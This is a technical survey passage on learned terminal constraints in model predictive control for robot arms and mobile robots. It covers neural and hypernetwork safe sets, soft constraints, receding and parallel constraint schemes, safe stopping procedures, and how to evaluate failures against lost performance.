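On the triple pendulum, VBOC needed less than 30 minutes to reach the accuracy that active learning reached after six hours. The Hamilton-Jacobi method did poorly, in part because it trained a new network in every round, so errors accumulated. VBOC had trouble with the largest system, where its error on new states was twice its error on the training data. The computation VBOC requires still grows exponentially with the number of joints.

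Lunardi and colleagues use such a network in the terminal constraint of an arm:

(1 − α)·φ(x) − speed ≥ 0.

Here φ(x) is the predicted maximum speed for the configuration and direction of motion in state x, and α is a safety margin between 0 and 1. With α = 0.2, a plan's final speed can be at most 80% of the predicted maximum. The set then contains only safe states as long as the network never overestimates the true maximum by more than 25%. In general, the margin allows for overestimates up to a factor of 1/(1 − α). A larger α makes failures rarer but restricts the planner more.

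Because the margin is proportional to the predicted speed, it protects least where the maximum speed is low, for example when a joint moves towards a nearby limit. With α = 0.2, it covers an error of 1.25 radians per second if the true maximum is 5, but only 0.125 if the true maximum is 0.5. An error of 0.125 is smaller than the typical error on the triple pendulum. Lunardi and colleagues found that their network was also less accurate at low speeds because few samples had low speeds, so they duplicated those samples before training.

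Their version accounts for obstacles by discarding configurations in which the arm touches one. It also requires the arm to stop within 45 steps, which makes the set smaller but reduces the computation needed for each sample. The slow-motion argument does not strictly hold under this time limit because slow motion takes longer, but a slower arm can usually stop sooner in another way.

For four moving joints, computing 600,000 samples took about 10 hours on a 32-core machine. For five joints, 1.2 million samples took about 72 hours. To control all six joints of the physical arm, Lunardi and colleagues reused the five-joint set and required every plan to end with the sixth joint at rest in a fixed position.

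### Terminal sets for newly observed obstacles

A safe set is computed for one arrangement of obstacles, so a mobile robot that discovers obstacles as it drives needs a new set for every new observation. For the robots in *Learning Maximal Safe Sets Using Hypernetworks for MPC-based Local Trajectory Planning* (Derajić, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2025), computing a set with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability took one to two seconds, but the planner ran ten times per second.

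Their solution is a hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network. Its input is a map of 100 × 100 cells covering 6 × 6 metres around the robot. Each cell contains the distance to the nearest obstacle, with negative values inside obstacles. The hypernetwork uses this map to generate about 3,600 weights for a small main network, which estimates V for any state of the robot. The terminal constraint requires this estimate to be at least zero at the end of the plan. At earlier steps, the robot only has to keep a non-negative distance from the observed obstacles.

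The hypernetwork has about 4.8 million parameters, but it runs only once per planning cycle and takes about 2 milliseconds. The optimiser has to make many queries, all of them to the small network. When Derajić and colleagues used one large network for both jobs, a ten-step plan took 1.6 seconds instead of 5.5 milliseconds.

For training, they collected 2,500 maps in a simulated warehouse and rotated and mirrored them to obtain 20,000. A Hamilton-Jacobi solver computed the labels for each map. They trained separate networks for two robot models:

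- A robot that drives at a constant 0.5 metres per second and can only steer. A safe state is one from which it can keep driving forever without a collision.
- A robot with limited linear and angular acceleration, whose safe set depends on its braking and turning distances.

The steering-only robot shows why the terminal set matters. At its maximum turning rate, its turning circle has a radius of 2 metres, so it must start turning at least 2 metres before a wide wall that it approaches head-on, but a plan of five 0.1-second steps covers only 25 centimetres.

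Derajić and colleagues compared their planner with two planners that had no learned terminal set. One required only a non-negative distance from obstacles at every planned step. The other also limited how much of the remaining distance the robot could close in one step. In simulation, each planner made 100 runs for every combination of robot, environment and horizon. A run succeeded if the robot reached its goal in time without a collision.

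With five-step plans, the success rate of the distance-only planner fell below 20%. The learned terminal set raised success by up to 52 percentage points over the better baseline. Its advantage persisted in a simulated house that was not in the training data. Planning took 5 to 13 milliseconds on average.

They also tested the steering-only model on a physical delivery robot, using the network trained in simulation without further adjustment. Each planner attempted ten arrangements of static obstacles at each horizon:

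| Planner | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance at every step | 0% | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| Limited rate of approach | 0% | 10% | 70% | 80% |
| Learned terminal set | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The learned set's advantage with five or ten steps is far too large to be chance, but with 30 steps the difference is only one arrangement. Planning took about 5 to 7 milliseconds with the learned set and 3 to 8 with the baselines. The experiments did not establish why the learned set still failed in some arrangements.

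### Terminal sets for moving obstacles

If obstacles move, the terminal set depends on where they will be after the plan ends. Stopping may not keep the robot safe, because a moving obstacle can still hit it.

Derajić, Bouzidi and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Neural Terminal Constraint for MPC-based Collision Avoidance in Dynamic Environments*, assume that every obstacle keeps its current velocity. Their hypernetwork receives two distance maps, 0.4 seconds apart, which together show where the obstacles are and how they are moving. During planning, these are the maps predicted for the end of the plan. The main network then estimates only the correction R in

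V(x) = F(x) − R(x),

where F is the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle. As described earlier, R is never negative, so states inside a predicted obstacle cannot count as safe. They can when the network estimates V directly, as in the method for static obstacles.

Learning only the correction is also easier, needing about 10 passes through the training data to reach the accuracy that direct estimation reached after 50. The data consisted of 40,000 simulated scenes, each with up to four obstacles moving at up to 1 metre per second in an 8 × 8 metre area. Computing the labels took about 20 hours on two graphics processors, and training took another 15 hours on one.

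In the simulated test, six obstacles moved in a corridor and bounced off its edges, which briefly violated the assumption of constant velocity. Across 100 starting arrangements, the method had the highest success rate at every horizon, and its advantage was clearest at short horizons.

In a physical test, pedestrians deliberately crossed the path of a robot that planned one second ahead. The baselines included a velocity-obstacle planner, which excludes velocities that would cause a collision if the obstacle kept moving as before.

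| Planner | Successful trials | Planning time | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance at every step | 4 of 10 | 2.9 ms | 13.0 s |
| Limited rate of approach | 7 of 10 | 3.1 ms | 14.0 s |
| Velocity obstacles | 7 of 10 | 6.9 ms | 14.7 s |
| Learned terminal set | 10 of 10 | 4.2 ms | 12.8 s |

Ten trials per planner are too few to establish an advantage over the two better baselines. If two planners were equally reliable and three of their 20 trials failed, all three failures would fall on the same planner about 21% of the time. With six failures, the number the distance-only planner had, this would happen about 1% of the time. Pedestrians also cannot repeat their movements exactly, so some trials may have been harder than others.

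### Why errors near the edge matter most

A learned set can include unsafe states, which allows plans to end where a collision is unavoidable, or exclude safe ones, which rules out good plans. Mean squared error, the usual training objective, penalises overestimates and underestimates of V equally, although their consequences differ.

A low average error is also weak evidence of safety. Suppose a network overestimates the cart's V by 0.3 metres everywhere. For positions from 0 to 10 metres and speeds from 0 to 6 metres per second, it wrongly classifies only about 2% of states as safe. But these states lie along the edge of the learned set, where a planner that maximises progress tends to end its plans.

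An error affecting 2% of states causes the planner with a two-second horizon to choose an input of −0.40 instead of −0.47 from p = 0, v = 4. After one second, the cart's stopping point is at 10.3 metres, so it will hit the wall at about 0.8 metres per second.

An underestimate of 0.3 metres would make the cart brake slightly harder from the same start. But a cart starting at 4.43 metres per second, which could still stop at 9.8 metres, would have no feasible plan.

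For static obstacles, Derajić and colleagues therefore gave errors near the edge more weight in training. They multiplied the squared error at each state by

1 + 1000·exp(−10V²).

With V in metres, the weight is 1,001 at the edge, about 83 half a metre away and almost 1 one metre away. For the steering-only robot, the share of all states wrongly classified as safe fell from 2.0% to 1.6%. The overlap between the learned and computed sets (the size of their intersection divided by the size of their union) rose from 0.92 to 0.94. Derajić points out that rotated or mirrored copies of the same map could appear in both the training and the test data, so these figures do not measure accuracy in new surroundings. The weighting also treats errors in both directions alike, so it does not favour caution.

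For moving obstacles, Derajić and colleagues added a penalty of exp(−V·V̂), where V̂ is the network's estimate of V. With their settings and no other restriction on the network, the best estimate near the edge of the safe set would be 5.5 times the true value. This makes the estimate steeper where it changes sign, so an error of a given size moves the edge less.

Accurate values of V̂ do not guarantee accurate gradients. The optimiser uses the gradient of V̂ to decide how to change a plan, so a wrong gradient can steer it in the wrong direction even if the learned set is nearly correct.

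### What a learned set leaves unguaranteed

The residual design keeps the obstacles on the map out of the set, but this does not prove recursive feasibility. According to Derajić, the proof requires the exact safe set for a fixed observation, and this set must be invariant under the planner's discrete-time model. But the labels come from a continuous-time model, and the network only approximates them.

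No terminal set can account for an obstacle that the robot has not yet detected. The robot has to detect obstacles while it can still avoid them, and whether it does depends on its speed and sensors. The accelerating robot needs 2 metres to stop from its top speed of 1 metre per second, and its map extends 3 metres ahead. That range is enough on open ground, but an obstacle hidden behind a corner may first appear much closer.

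Even when the robot detects a new obstacle in time, its state may lie outside the updated safe set. Derajić therefore recommends checking the robot's state whenever the set changes, or adding a margin beforehand. The check may reveal the problem too late to solve it, while a margin leaves room for the set to shrink.

Successive sets must also be compatible for the problem to stay feasible. The hypernetwork generates a new set in every planning cycle, and small differences between estimates can leave the previous plan's endpoint outside the new set even if no new obstacle has appeared.

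If moving obstacles follow their predicted paths, the exact safe sets for successive moments are compatible. Whenever the robot can avoid the obstacles from now on, some input leads to a state from which it can still avoid them from the next moment on. If a pedestrian changes direction, the prediction is wrong and this compatibility no longer holds.

### Proving that a network's set is invariant

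Lunardi and colleagues sampled states near the edges of their sets to estimate how often invariance fails, but sampling cannot rule out a failure between the samples. A proof of invariance has to show that from every state with V̂(x) ≥ 0, some allowed input leads to a state with V̂ ≥ 0. Lunardi and colleagues describe two common approaches.

One method of proof uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how quickly a function can change. Let m(x) be the largest value of V̂ that the system can reach one step after x. If m is 0.1 at a sampled state and L is 10, m cannot fall below zero within a distance of 0.01 from that state. The proof needs enough samples for these neighbourhoods to cover the whole set.

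If every state variable ranges from 0 to 1 and each sample covers a small cube with sides of 0.02, two variables require 2,500 samples. Six require about 16 billion, and twelve require more than 10²⁰. A tight bound on L is also hard to find for a neural network. Simple bounds are the product of the largest possible effect of each layer, although these effects rarely occur together. If the bound on L is ten times too high, the proof needs ten times as many samples along every variable.

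This approach can't certify the largest safe set. At the edge of that set for the cart, the best input only keeps the stopping point at the wall, so m is zero and the neighbourhood has zero size. The certified set must be small enough that, from every state in it, some input moves the state strictly inside the set.

The other approach alternates between a learner and a verifier. The learner trains a network, and the verifier searches the whole set for a state from which no allowed input keeps the system inside. If the verifier finds one, the learner adds it to the training data and trains again. If the verifier proves that none exists, the set is control-invariant under the model.

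The exhaustive search is difficult in a network of ReLU units because the verifier may have to consider every combination of units being on or off. A ReLU unit is off when its input is negative, and outputs zero; it is on when its input is positive, and passes the input on unchanged. With 512 units, as many hidden units as Lunardi and colleagues use, there are up to 2⁵¹² combinations, or about 10¹⁵⁴. A good verifier can exclude many of them at once, but in the worst case its running time still grows exponentially with the number of units. Lunardi and colleagues use smooth units instead of ReLUs, so a verifier would need a different method or an approximation of their network.

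Either kind of proof applies only to the dynamics model used in the check. If the real next state may differ from the prediction by up to η, the proof must show that V̂ stays non-negative for every next state within η of the prediction. With a hypernetwork, the proof would also have to cover every main network that the hypernetwork could generate, or the robot would have to repeat the proof within each 0.1-second planning cycle.

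## What the controller does when the terminal constraint cannot be met

With a proxy terminal set, the planning problem can become infeasible while the system is still in a safe state, but the controller must apply an input at the next step. It can relax the terminal constraint, keep following its last feasible plan, or require a state earlier in the plan to lie in the set. If it finds no new plan in time, it can try to bring the system to a safe stop.

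### Softening the terminal constraint

A soft constraint allows a violation at a price. For the cart with exact brakes and a two-second horizon, the softened terminal constraint is

p(2) + v(2)²/2 ≤ 10 + s, with s ≥ 0,

and the controller maximises p(2) − w·s. The slack s is the distance by which the planned stopping point may lie beyond the wall. The engineer chooses the weight w.

If w is large enough, the softened problem has the same solution as the original whenever the original has one, and the penalty is called exact. *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2000) discusses the use of such penalties in MPC. The weight has to exceed the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best achievable result improves as the constraint loosens. From p = 0, v = 4, loosening the constraint by one centimetre lets the controller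 plan to move the cart 0.37 centimetres further, so the multiplier is 0.37.

| Penalty | First input | Planned stopping point |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | −0.47 | 10 m |
| 0.5 s | −0.47 | 10 m |
| 0.3 s | +0.50 | 14.4 m |
| 10 s² | −0.46 | 10.02 m |

With a weight of 0.3, the cart accelerates. After one second it can no longer avoid hitting the wall at about 3 metres per second, although a safe plan existed. The quadratic penalty is never exact, because its slope is zero at s = 0, so a tiny violation adds almost nothing to the objective.

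The multiplier also changes with the state. For a plan that ends at 1 metre per second it can be 0.6, so a weight of 0.5 would be too small. The weight must exceed every multiplier that can occur, and for a robot these multipliers are hard to find. Choosing a very large weight to be sure can do harm, as *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* shows with an example.

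### Why softening does not make the system safe

If no plan meets the original constraint, the softened problem still returns a plan. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this for buildings, where the plan minimises the ordinary cost plus the weighted violation, and its violation approaches the smallest possible as the weight grows. In other applications, the plan with the smallest possible violation may still end in a crash.

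*ElastiQP* (Morton, Arrizabalaga and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a robot backed into a corner of its workspace while an obstacle moves towards it. No input can satisfy all the constraints. The robot hits the obstacle if the penalty for crossing the walls is higher, and crosses the walls if the penalty for hitting the obstacle is higher. A linear penalty confines the violation to the constraints that conflict, whereas a quadratic one spreads it to others that the robot could have met in full.

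Softening only the terminal constraint may not produce a plan. In the example with weak brakes, the cart was at 6.90 metres after two seconds, moving at 2.73 metres per second. According to the model, two more seconds of full braking would take it to 10.36 metres, so the position limit alone rules out every plan. The engineer would have to soften that limit as well. The controller would then brake as hard as it could, but the cart would still hit the wall.

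One second earlier, the collision was already unavoidable, but the model predicted a stop exactly at the wall, so the slack would have been zero. With a learned model, zero slack shows only that the predicted states meet the constraints. *GP--RL--MPC* (2026), which plans with a Gaussian-process model, likewise warns that soft constraints on predicted states do not guarantee that the real plant obeys its limits.

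Even if the model is exact, the slack allows plans to end outside the terminal set, possibly in states with no safe continuation. Lunardi and colleagues show this in a simulation of a three-joint arm. After a few steps, the last planned state left the learned set. The controller incurred the penalty and kept running, and a joint hit its limit after about 0.4 seconds. A second controller had the same soft constraint but started a stopping procedure as soon as the plan left the set, and brought the arm to rest without a violation.

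Full relaxation also removes the usual guarantee that the system converges to its target. Zeilinger, Morari and Jones (2014), in *Soft Constrained Model Predictive Control with Robust Stability Guarantees*, explain that the standard proof needs an input to append to the old plan and a total cost that falls at every step. If the plan ends too far from the target, the local controller may need an input beyond the allowed limits. If it ends closer but outside the state limits, the penalties for violating those limits may raise the total cost.

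One remedy for linear systems is to soften the state limits but keep a hard terminal constraint, with a larger terminal set that has to respect only the input limits. This suits state limits that the system may briefly exceed, such as a comfortable room temperature, but not limits that it must never cross, such as a wall.

### Following the last feasible plan

Instead of relaxing the constraint, the controller can fall back on the last plan that satisfied it. SafeMPC and the predictive safety filter do this with a backup controller at the end of the plan. Lunardi and colleagues ask when the fallback is safe without a backup controller. Their hard terminal-constraint scheme works as follows:

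1. Solve the planning problem with the terminal set S.
2. If it has a solution, store the plan and apply its first input.
3. If it has none, apply the next input of the stored plan.
4. Measure the new state and return to the first step.

Suppose a small aeroplane circles through three safe positions, from A to B to C and back to A, with each leg taking one step. The proxy set contains only A, so it is not control-invariant.

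With a horizon of N = 3, a plan that starts at A also ends at A and is feasible. One step later the aeroplane is at B, and a three-step plan from there ends at B, which is outside the terminal set, so the problem is infeasible. The controller follows the old plan to C and then to A, where the problem is feasible again.

The theorem behind this scheme uses backward reachable sets. Write Bⱼ(S) for the states from which the system can reach S in exactly j steps without breaking a constraint, with B₀(S) = S. The scheme is safe if, for some k from 0 to N−1,

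Bₖ(S) ⊆ B_N(S).

Lunardi and colleagues call a set S back-and-forth-N-step control-invariant if every state that can reach S in k steps can also reach it in N steps.

The proof counts the steps left in the stored plan before the system reaches S. When the controller finds a plan, N steps remain. If the next problems are all infeasible, the system follows the stored plan and the count falls by one at each step until it reaches 0, so at some point it equals k. The system is then in Bₖ(S), and by assumption also in B_N(S), so a new N-step plan into S exists.

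For the aeroplane with N = 3, the condition holds for k = 0. With N = 4, it holds for k = 1. In that case, a plan can end at A only if it starts at C, one step before A, so the problem is infeasible at A and B but feasible each time the aeroplane returns to C.

A controller that falls back on a stored plan may run the system for up to N steps on inputs chosen in advance, without correction from new measurements. If the cart with weak brakes follows a stored plan through two seconds of full braking, it ends up 0.4 metres further along and 0.4 metres per second faster than planned. A fallback that the learned model predicts to be safe can therefore miss the terminal set.

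### Sets that the system may leave and re-enter

The aeroplane's set is useful because the system can leave it and come back. Lunardi and colleagues define several classes of such sets, and in each the system must obey all its constraints while it is outside the set.

| Class | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Control-invariant | S ⊆ B₁(S) | From every state in S, the system can be in S one step later |
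| K-step control-invariant | S ⊆ B_K(S) | From every state in S, it can be in S exactly K steps later |
| Up-to-N-step | S ⊆ B_K(S) for some K from 1 to N | The same, with one K for all states |
| Within-N-step | S ⊆ B₁(S) ∪ … ∪ B_N(S) | It can return within N steps, and the number may differ between states |
| Back-and-forth-N-step | Bₖ(S) ⊆ B_N(S) for some k from 0 to N−1 | States k steps before S can also reach S in N steps |
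| Back-and-forth-within-N-step | Bᵣ(S) ⊆ Bᵣ₊₁(S) ∪ … ∪ B_N(S) for some r from 0 to N−1 | States r steps before S can also reach S in some larger number of steps, up to N |

Every control-invariant set belongs to all the wider classes. A K-step set with K ≤ N is also a back-and-forth-N-step set, because a state N−K steps before S can go to S and then return to it in K more steps, for a total of N.

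For an ordinary backward reachable set, the engineer chooses the target in advance, such as all states at rest. Here S is its own target, so computing the backward reachable set can test whether a given S qualifies but does not directly produce one.

Work on continuous-time systems uses the same idea under the name recurrence. *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) replaces invariant sets with sets that the system may leave as long as it returns within a time limit. *Filtering for Liveness* (2026) gives the example of a quadrotor that can measure its position only in certain separate regions. It could never finish its task if it had to stay in one region, but it can fly between regions as long as it reaches one often enough.

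### A constraint that moves along the plan

A plan can be safe even if its last state lies outside S. If S contains only safe states and the plan passes through S at any step, the system can follow the plan to that state and remain safe from there. The natural constraint would be that at least one planned state lies in S, but this is an either-or condition across the steps, which optimisers handle badly.

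The receding-constraint scheme of Lunardi and colleagues therefore keeps track of one step, r, at which the plan must be in S:

1. Find a first plan that ends in S, and set r = N.
2. Apply the first input of the plan and lower r by one, because the safe state is now one step closer.
3. Solve the next problem with two terminal-set constraints. The state at step r must lie in S. The last state should also lie in S, but this constraint is soft.
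4. If a state after step r lies in S, set r to the latest such step.
5. Return to the second step.

For the aeroplane, with N = 3 and a return to A in exactly three steps, this gives:

| Time | Planned positions | Step that must lie in the set | Does the plan end in the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C, A | 3 | Yes |
| 1 | B, C, A, B | 2 | No |
| 2 | C, A, B, C | 1 | No |
| 3 | A, B, C, A | 0 | Yes, so r returns to 3 |

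Unlike the scheme with a hard terminal constraint, this one has a feasible problem at every step and can respond to each new measurement.

Lunardi and colleagues prove recursive feasibility if S is up-to-N-step control-invariant and the penalty on the last state is exact. While r falls, the rest of the old plan always satisfies the hard constraint. When r reaches N−K, the planned state at that step lies in S, and the system can return to S exactly K steps later, at the last step of the plan. The soft constraint can then be met, and the exact penalty ensures that the plan meets it. The controller moves r to the end of the plan, and the process repeats.

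The proof requires the model to be exact from the first step on. If the real state differs from the predicted one, the old plan may no longer pass through S at step r−1, and the hard constraint can become infeasible. In tests on a three-joint arm, both constraints were soft. The moving one had a weight of 10,000 to approximate a hard constraint, and the terminal one had a weight of 100.

### The error in the earlier proof

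In the 2024 conference paper that introduced the receding constraint, Lunardi and colleagues used a weaker condition, which required only that the system could return to S within N steps. The number of steps could differ from state to state. In their 2026 paper, they point out that the 2024 proof was wrong because it treated the state that satisfies the moving constraint as fixed. The constraint only requires the state at step r to be in S, and each new plan may choose a different state in S.

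Suppose the horizon is three and S includes the states a and b. From a, the system can return to S only after exactly three steps, and from b only after exactly one.

- The current plan passes through a at step 2. It ends one step later, outside S. The old proof relies on a return two plans later, when the system is at a and has three steps to get back.
- The next plan replaces a with b at step 1, perhaps because that is cheaper. It ends two steps after b, again outside S.
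- One step later, the system is at b and r is zero. A three-step plan from b cannot end in S either, so the controller has no safe state left to rely on.

An optimiser that always finds a feasible plan when one exists would avoid this trap, because the route through b was already available for the first of these plans and would have ended in S. But the optimisers that run on robots search locally and can miss such a route.

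Under the corrected condition, switching states does no harm because all states in S share the same return time K. *Receding-Constraint and Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control*, by Fontanari, Lunardi and colleagues, had already used a version of this condition that required a return in an exact number of steps no larger than the horizon.

### Solving several problems in parallel

A computer with several processor cores can handle the either-or condition directly by trying each option. Fontanari, Lunardi and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control*, proposed the following scheme:

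1. For each step p from 1 to N, solve a separate problem in which the state at step p must lie in S.
2. Among all the plans found, choose the one that is in S furthest ahead.
3. If there is no such plan, continue with the previous one.
4. Apply the first input and repeat.

When the aeroplane is at B, the problems for p = 1 and p = 3 are infeasible, but the one for p = 2 has a solution.

Lunardi and colleagues prove that this scheme is recursively feasible if S is back-and-forth-within-N-step control-invariant. Their proof uses the number of steps to the furthest planned state in S, which falls by at most one per time step. When this number reaches the r in the definition, the system is in Bᵣ(S), so it can also reach S in j steps for some j with r < j ≤ N, and the problem for p = j is feasible. After the controller applies the first input of that problem's solution, S is j − 1 steps away,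 which is at least r, so the number never falls below r.

The condition is weaker than the one for the receding constraint because each plan needs only one state in S. The receding scheme can move its constraint back to the end only if a single plan has states in S at two steps, r and N.

With fewer than N cores, the controller must choose which steps to try. Fontanari and colleagues always include the step at which the rest of the previous plan enters S, since that problem has a known solution. They tested three ways to choose steps for the remaining cores. Using the last steps of the horizon preserves recursive feasibility under the same condition as the receding constraint. Spacing the steps evenly also preserves it, but requires a slightly stronger condition. Choosing the steps at which the previous plan came closest to S can lose recursive feasibility, because it may leave out the last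 step.

### How nearly learned sets meet the conditions

No one has a practical method for computing these sets exactly for a robot arm, but a set trained to approximate an invariant one might at least meet a weaker condition. Lunardi and colleagues tested this on their learned sets for four and five moving joints. They sampled 100,000 states near the sets' edges and used an optimiser to search for a path that met each condition, with horizons of up to 45 steps. The table shows how often the search failed.

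| Condition | Four joints | Five joints |
|---|---|---|
| Control-invariant | 0.91% | 0.72% |
| Up-to-N-step | 0.69% | 0.56% |
| Within-N-step | 0.62% | 0.52% |
| Back-and-forth-N-step | 0.031% | 0.079% |
| Back-and-forth-within-N-step | 0.02% | 0.071% |

The condition for the receding constraint removed only about a quarter of the failures, while the two back-and-forth conditions removed at least 89%. So if the receding scheme performs much better than an ordinary terminal constraint in practice, its weaker condition on the set is unlikely to be the main reason.

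A failed search does not prove that no path exists, since the optimiser may have missed one. But the theorems require the condition to hold at every relevant state, so even a failure rate of 0.02% means they do not apply to these sets. A robot with a horizon shorter than 45 steps would also have fewer ways to return.

### Stopping safely

Because none of the conditions is certain to hold, Lunardi and colleagues add a procedure for stopping the robot. It uses the last planned state known to lie in S:

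1. The controller follows its last accepted plan towards that state.
2. Before the robot gets there, a second processor computes a path from that state to an equilibrium, where the robot can remain at rest.
3. The first processor keeps looking for a new plan. If it finds one that again guarantees a later state in S, normal operation resumes.
4. If the robot reaches the state without a new plan, it follows the computed path and stops.

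If the computation takes L + 1 steps, it has to start while the safe state is at least L + 1 steps away. A hard terminal constraint leaves almost the whole horizon for the computation, because the safe state is the last one in the plan. With a receding constraint, the safe state may be much closer.

In the earlier example with a gap in the cart's set, the last feasible plan takes the cart to p = 5.5, v = 3. While the cart is on its way there, the second processor calculates that three more seconds of full braking will stop it exactly at the wall. The stop is unnecessary, because a new plan exists once the cart arrives.

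From rest, the controller can start the task again, and in simulations this sometimes allowed the arm to complete it.

Although S need not be invariant, the guarantee requires three other things.

Every state in S must allow the robot to stop within M steps. If the set wrongly includes p = 9, v = 3, the cart can reach that state and have no stopping path. A safety margin on the learned set makes this less likely but cannot rule it out. Lunardi and colleagues do not check whether each new plan strictly meets the learned constraint, because doing so caused many unnecessary stops. The supposedly safe state may therefore lie slightly outside S, and the margin has to cover this error too.

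If the computation does not finish in time, the robot arrives at the last safe state without a path to follow. A smaller M makes the problem easier to solve, but it also shrinks the set and slows the robot down. In the first version of the receding scheme, the stopping path had to be ready within one 5-millisecond time step, but computing it could take 80 milliseconds. The newer version runs only one optimisation step, which is almost always fast enough.

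Lunardi and colleagues also considered keeping the safe state fixed from one plan to the next, so that the second processor can begin early with the exact starting point. The controller then cannot improve that part of the plan, and this option performed poorly in their simulations.

The model must also be accurate for both the rest of the old plan and the stopping path. The cart with weak brakes would still hit the wall, because its stopping path would come from the same wrong model.

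With a learned model, the controller must allow for prediction error along the old plan, at the safe state and along the stopping path. Unlike SafeMPC, the three schemes here have no built-in allowance for this error, so Lunardi and colleagues added margins by hand when they tested the schemes with model errors.

### When standing still is not safe

The stopping procedure also assumes that the system can remain safely at rest. This is true of an arm bolted to a table among fixed obstacles, provided the motors can hold the arm's weight. But the circling aeroplane has no equilibrium in the air, and a walking robot in mid-stride may have to take another step before it can stand.

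For such machines, the engineer can replace the equilibrium with another set in which the system can remain. The aeroplane could return to its circle, since A, B and C together form a control-invariant set. The argument for the safe stop still holds as long as the system can reach the new set in time from every state in S.

Moving obstacles can also hit a robot at rest, so stopping does not help the cornered robot of Morton and colleagues, for example. The refuge would have to stay clear of every obstacle's predicted path. Lunardi and colleagues treat only fixed obstacles and leave sets that also depend on the obstacles' states to future work.

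## Measuring failures and lost performance on the same runs

A test of a terminal set has to measure lost performance as well as failures, because a robot that never moves never hits anything. It should measure both on the same runs, because a controller that fails the hard tasks can appear to lose little performance on the ones it completes.

### Three kinds of cost

A terminal constraint can reduce the number of states from which planning can start, make the robot move more cautiously, and increase computation. Reducing one of these effects can worsen another. For example, a longer horizon lets the controller start from more states but takes more computation.

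The controller's domain of attraction is the set of states from which planning can start. In an example in *Model Predictive Control for setpoint tracking* (2024), this domain is larger if the plan may end at any resting state than if it must end at the target. *A Feasibility Governor for Enlarging the Region of Attraction* (2020) shows that, for a position-and-velocity system like the cart, a longer horizon also enlarges the domain, even with the same terminal set.

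If the cart's plans must end at rest, an N-step plan can start at no more than N metres per second, however far away the wall is, because the brakes remove at most 1 metre per second in each one-second step. If the terminal set is the full safe set, only the distance to the wall limits the starting speed.

| Where the plan must end | Highest starting speed 8 m from the wall | Highest starting speed 30 m from the wall |
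|---|---|---|
| At rest, N = 2 | 2 m/s | 2 m/s |
| At rest, N = 4 | 4 m/s | 4 m/s |
| In the full safe set | √(2 × 8) = 4 m/s | √(2 × 30) ≈ 7.7 m/s |

Four-step plans that end at rest exclude almost no safe speeds up to 8 metres from the wall, but they exclude more as the distance grows. They admit about 70% of all safe combinations of forward speed and distance up to 30 metres, while two-step plans admit about 38%.

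The permitted speed also depends on how strong the engineer assumes the brakes to be. At 8 metres it is 4.0 metres per second for a braking strength of 1, 3.58 for 0.8 and 3.46 for a cautious bound of 0.75. If the real brakes deliver 0.8, the performance lost by not knowing their exact strength is the drop from 3.58 to 3.46, about 3%. The drop from 4.0 to 3.58 does not count as lost performance, because the cart could not have stopped in time from the higher speed.

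More cautious motion takes longer. Suppose the cart, with full-strength brakes, starts at rest 30 metres from the wall and must come to rest at the wall. The fastest trip takes 11 seconds: five of acceleration, one of coasting and five of braking. If every N-step plan must end at rest, the cart can cruise at only N − 1 metres per second, because it must be able to brake to a stop in the plan's remaining N − 1 steps. The trip then takes 13 seconds with four-step plans and 31 with two-step plans. With the full safe set as terminal set, even a two-step planner that maximises progress makes the trip in 11 seconds.

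The third consideration, computation time, matters because the controller has to finish each plan within one time step. A terminal set adds a constraint, but it can also allow a shorter horizon. In the delivery-robot test by Derajić and colleagues, five-step plans with the learned set succeeded as often as the better baseline's 30-step plans, and planning took an average of 4.9 milliseconds instead of 7.8. With moving obstacles, their method's success rates were up to 30% higher than the best baseline's, with similar computational effort.

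Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Robust Data-Driven Model Predictive Control with Terminal Ingredients*, found a similar trade-off for a simulated inverted pendulum. Their controller plans directly with noisy recorded data instead of a fitted model, and they compute the terminal set from the same data. It performed about as well as a controller with a longer horizon and no terminal set, and needed less computation while running but more beforehand to design the set. Its advantage over a controller whose plans had to end exactly at the target was largest at short horizons, and at longer horizons the two behaved similarly.

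### Defining the cost surplus

The cost surplus expresses lost performance as a percentage:

cost surplus = 100% × (average of J/J* − 1).

J is the closed-loop cost of a run, and J* is the cost of a reference solution from the same start, usually the best one an optimiser finds when it plans the whole run at once. If the cost is travel time, the cart's J on the 30-metre trip exceeds J* by 18% with four-step plans that end at rest and by 182% with two-step plans.

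The formula averages ratios, so every run counts equally. Suppose a controller incurs costs of 15 and 110 on two runs whose optimal costs are 10 and 100. The ratios are 1.5 and 1.1, so the surplus is 30%, although the total cost is only 14% above the optimal total. A large surplus can therefore come from a few short tasks with low optimal costs.

The baseline for comparing costs matters just as much. In their 2024 conference paper on the receding constraint, Lunardi and colleagues used a controller without a terminal constraint as the baseline and compared costs only for completed tasks. The learned set raised the cost by at most 0.042%. In their 2026 study, they used a full-length optimum as the baseline and let the robot restart after a safe stop. The costs of similar controllers exceeded that optimum by 15% or more. The two figures measure different things, so they do not show that performance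 got worse.

### A test protocol

A test of a proxy terminal set needs the following:

1. **Identical starts.** Every controller runs from the same states, including some in which the robot is already moving. The tester also counts the starts from which each controller finds no first plan.
2. **A baseline without a terminal constraint.** It shows how many failures there are to prevent.
3. **A zero-velocity baseline.** Its plans must end at rest. A learned set is hardly worth the effort if it costs as much as this simple alternative.
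4. **Several horizons and safety margins.** The tester varies one at a time, with the same starts throughout.
5. **Perturbed dynamics.** The simulated robot changes while the controller keeps its old model.
6. **The same fallback for every controller.** Otherwise the test measures the fallback together with the terminal set.

Identical starts also allow a sharper comparison, scenario by scenario. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026), a study of cooperating robots, counts the scenarios in which only the new method succeeds and those in which only the reference does. Scenarios in which both succeed or both fail do not affect the difference between these counts, so a few very hard scenarios cannot distort it.

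Some statistical tests require independent runs, but runs of different controllers from the same start are not independent. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a method that picks one controller at random for each start on the shared list and ignores the results of the others. Unlike paired counting, which uses all the data, this method discards much of it.

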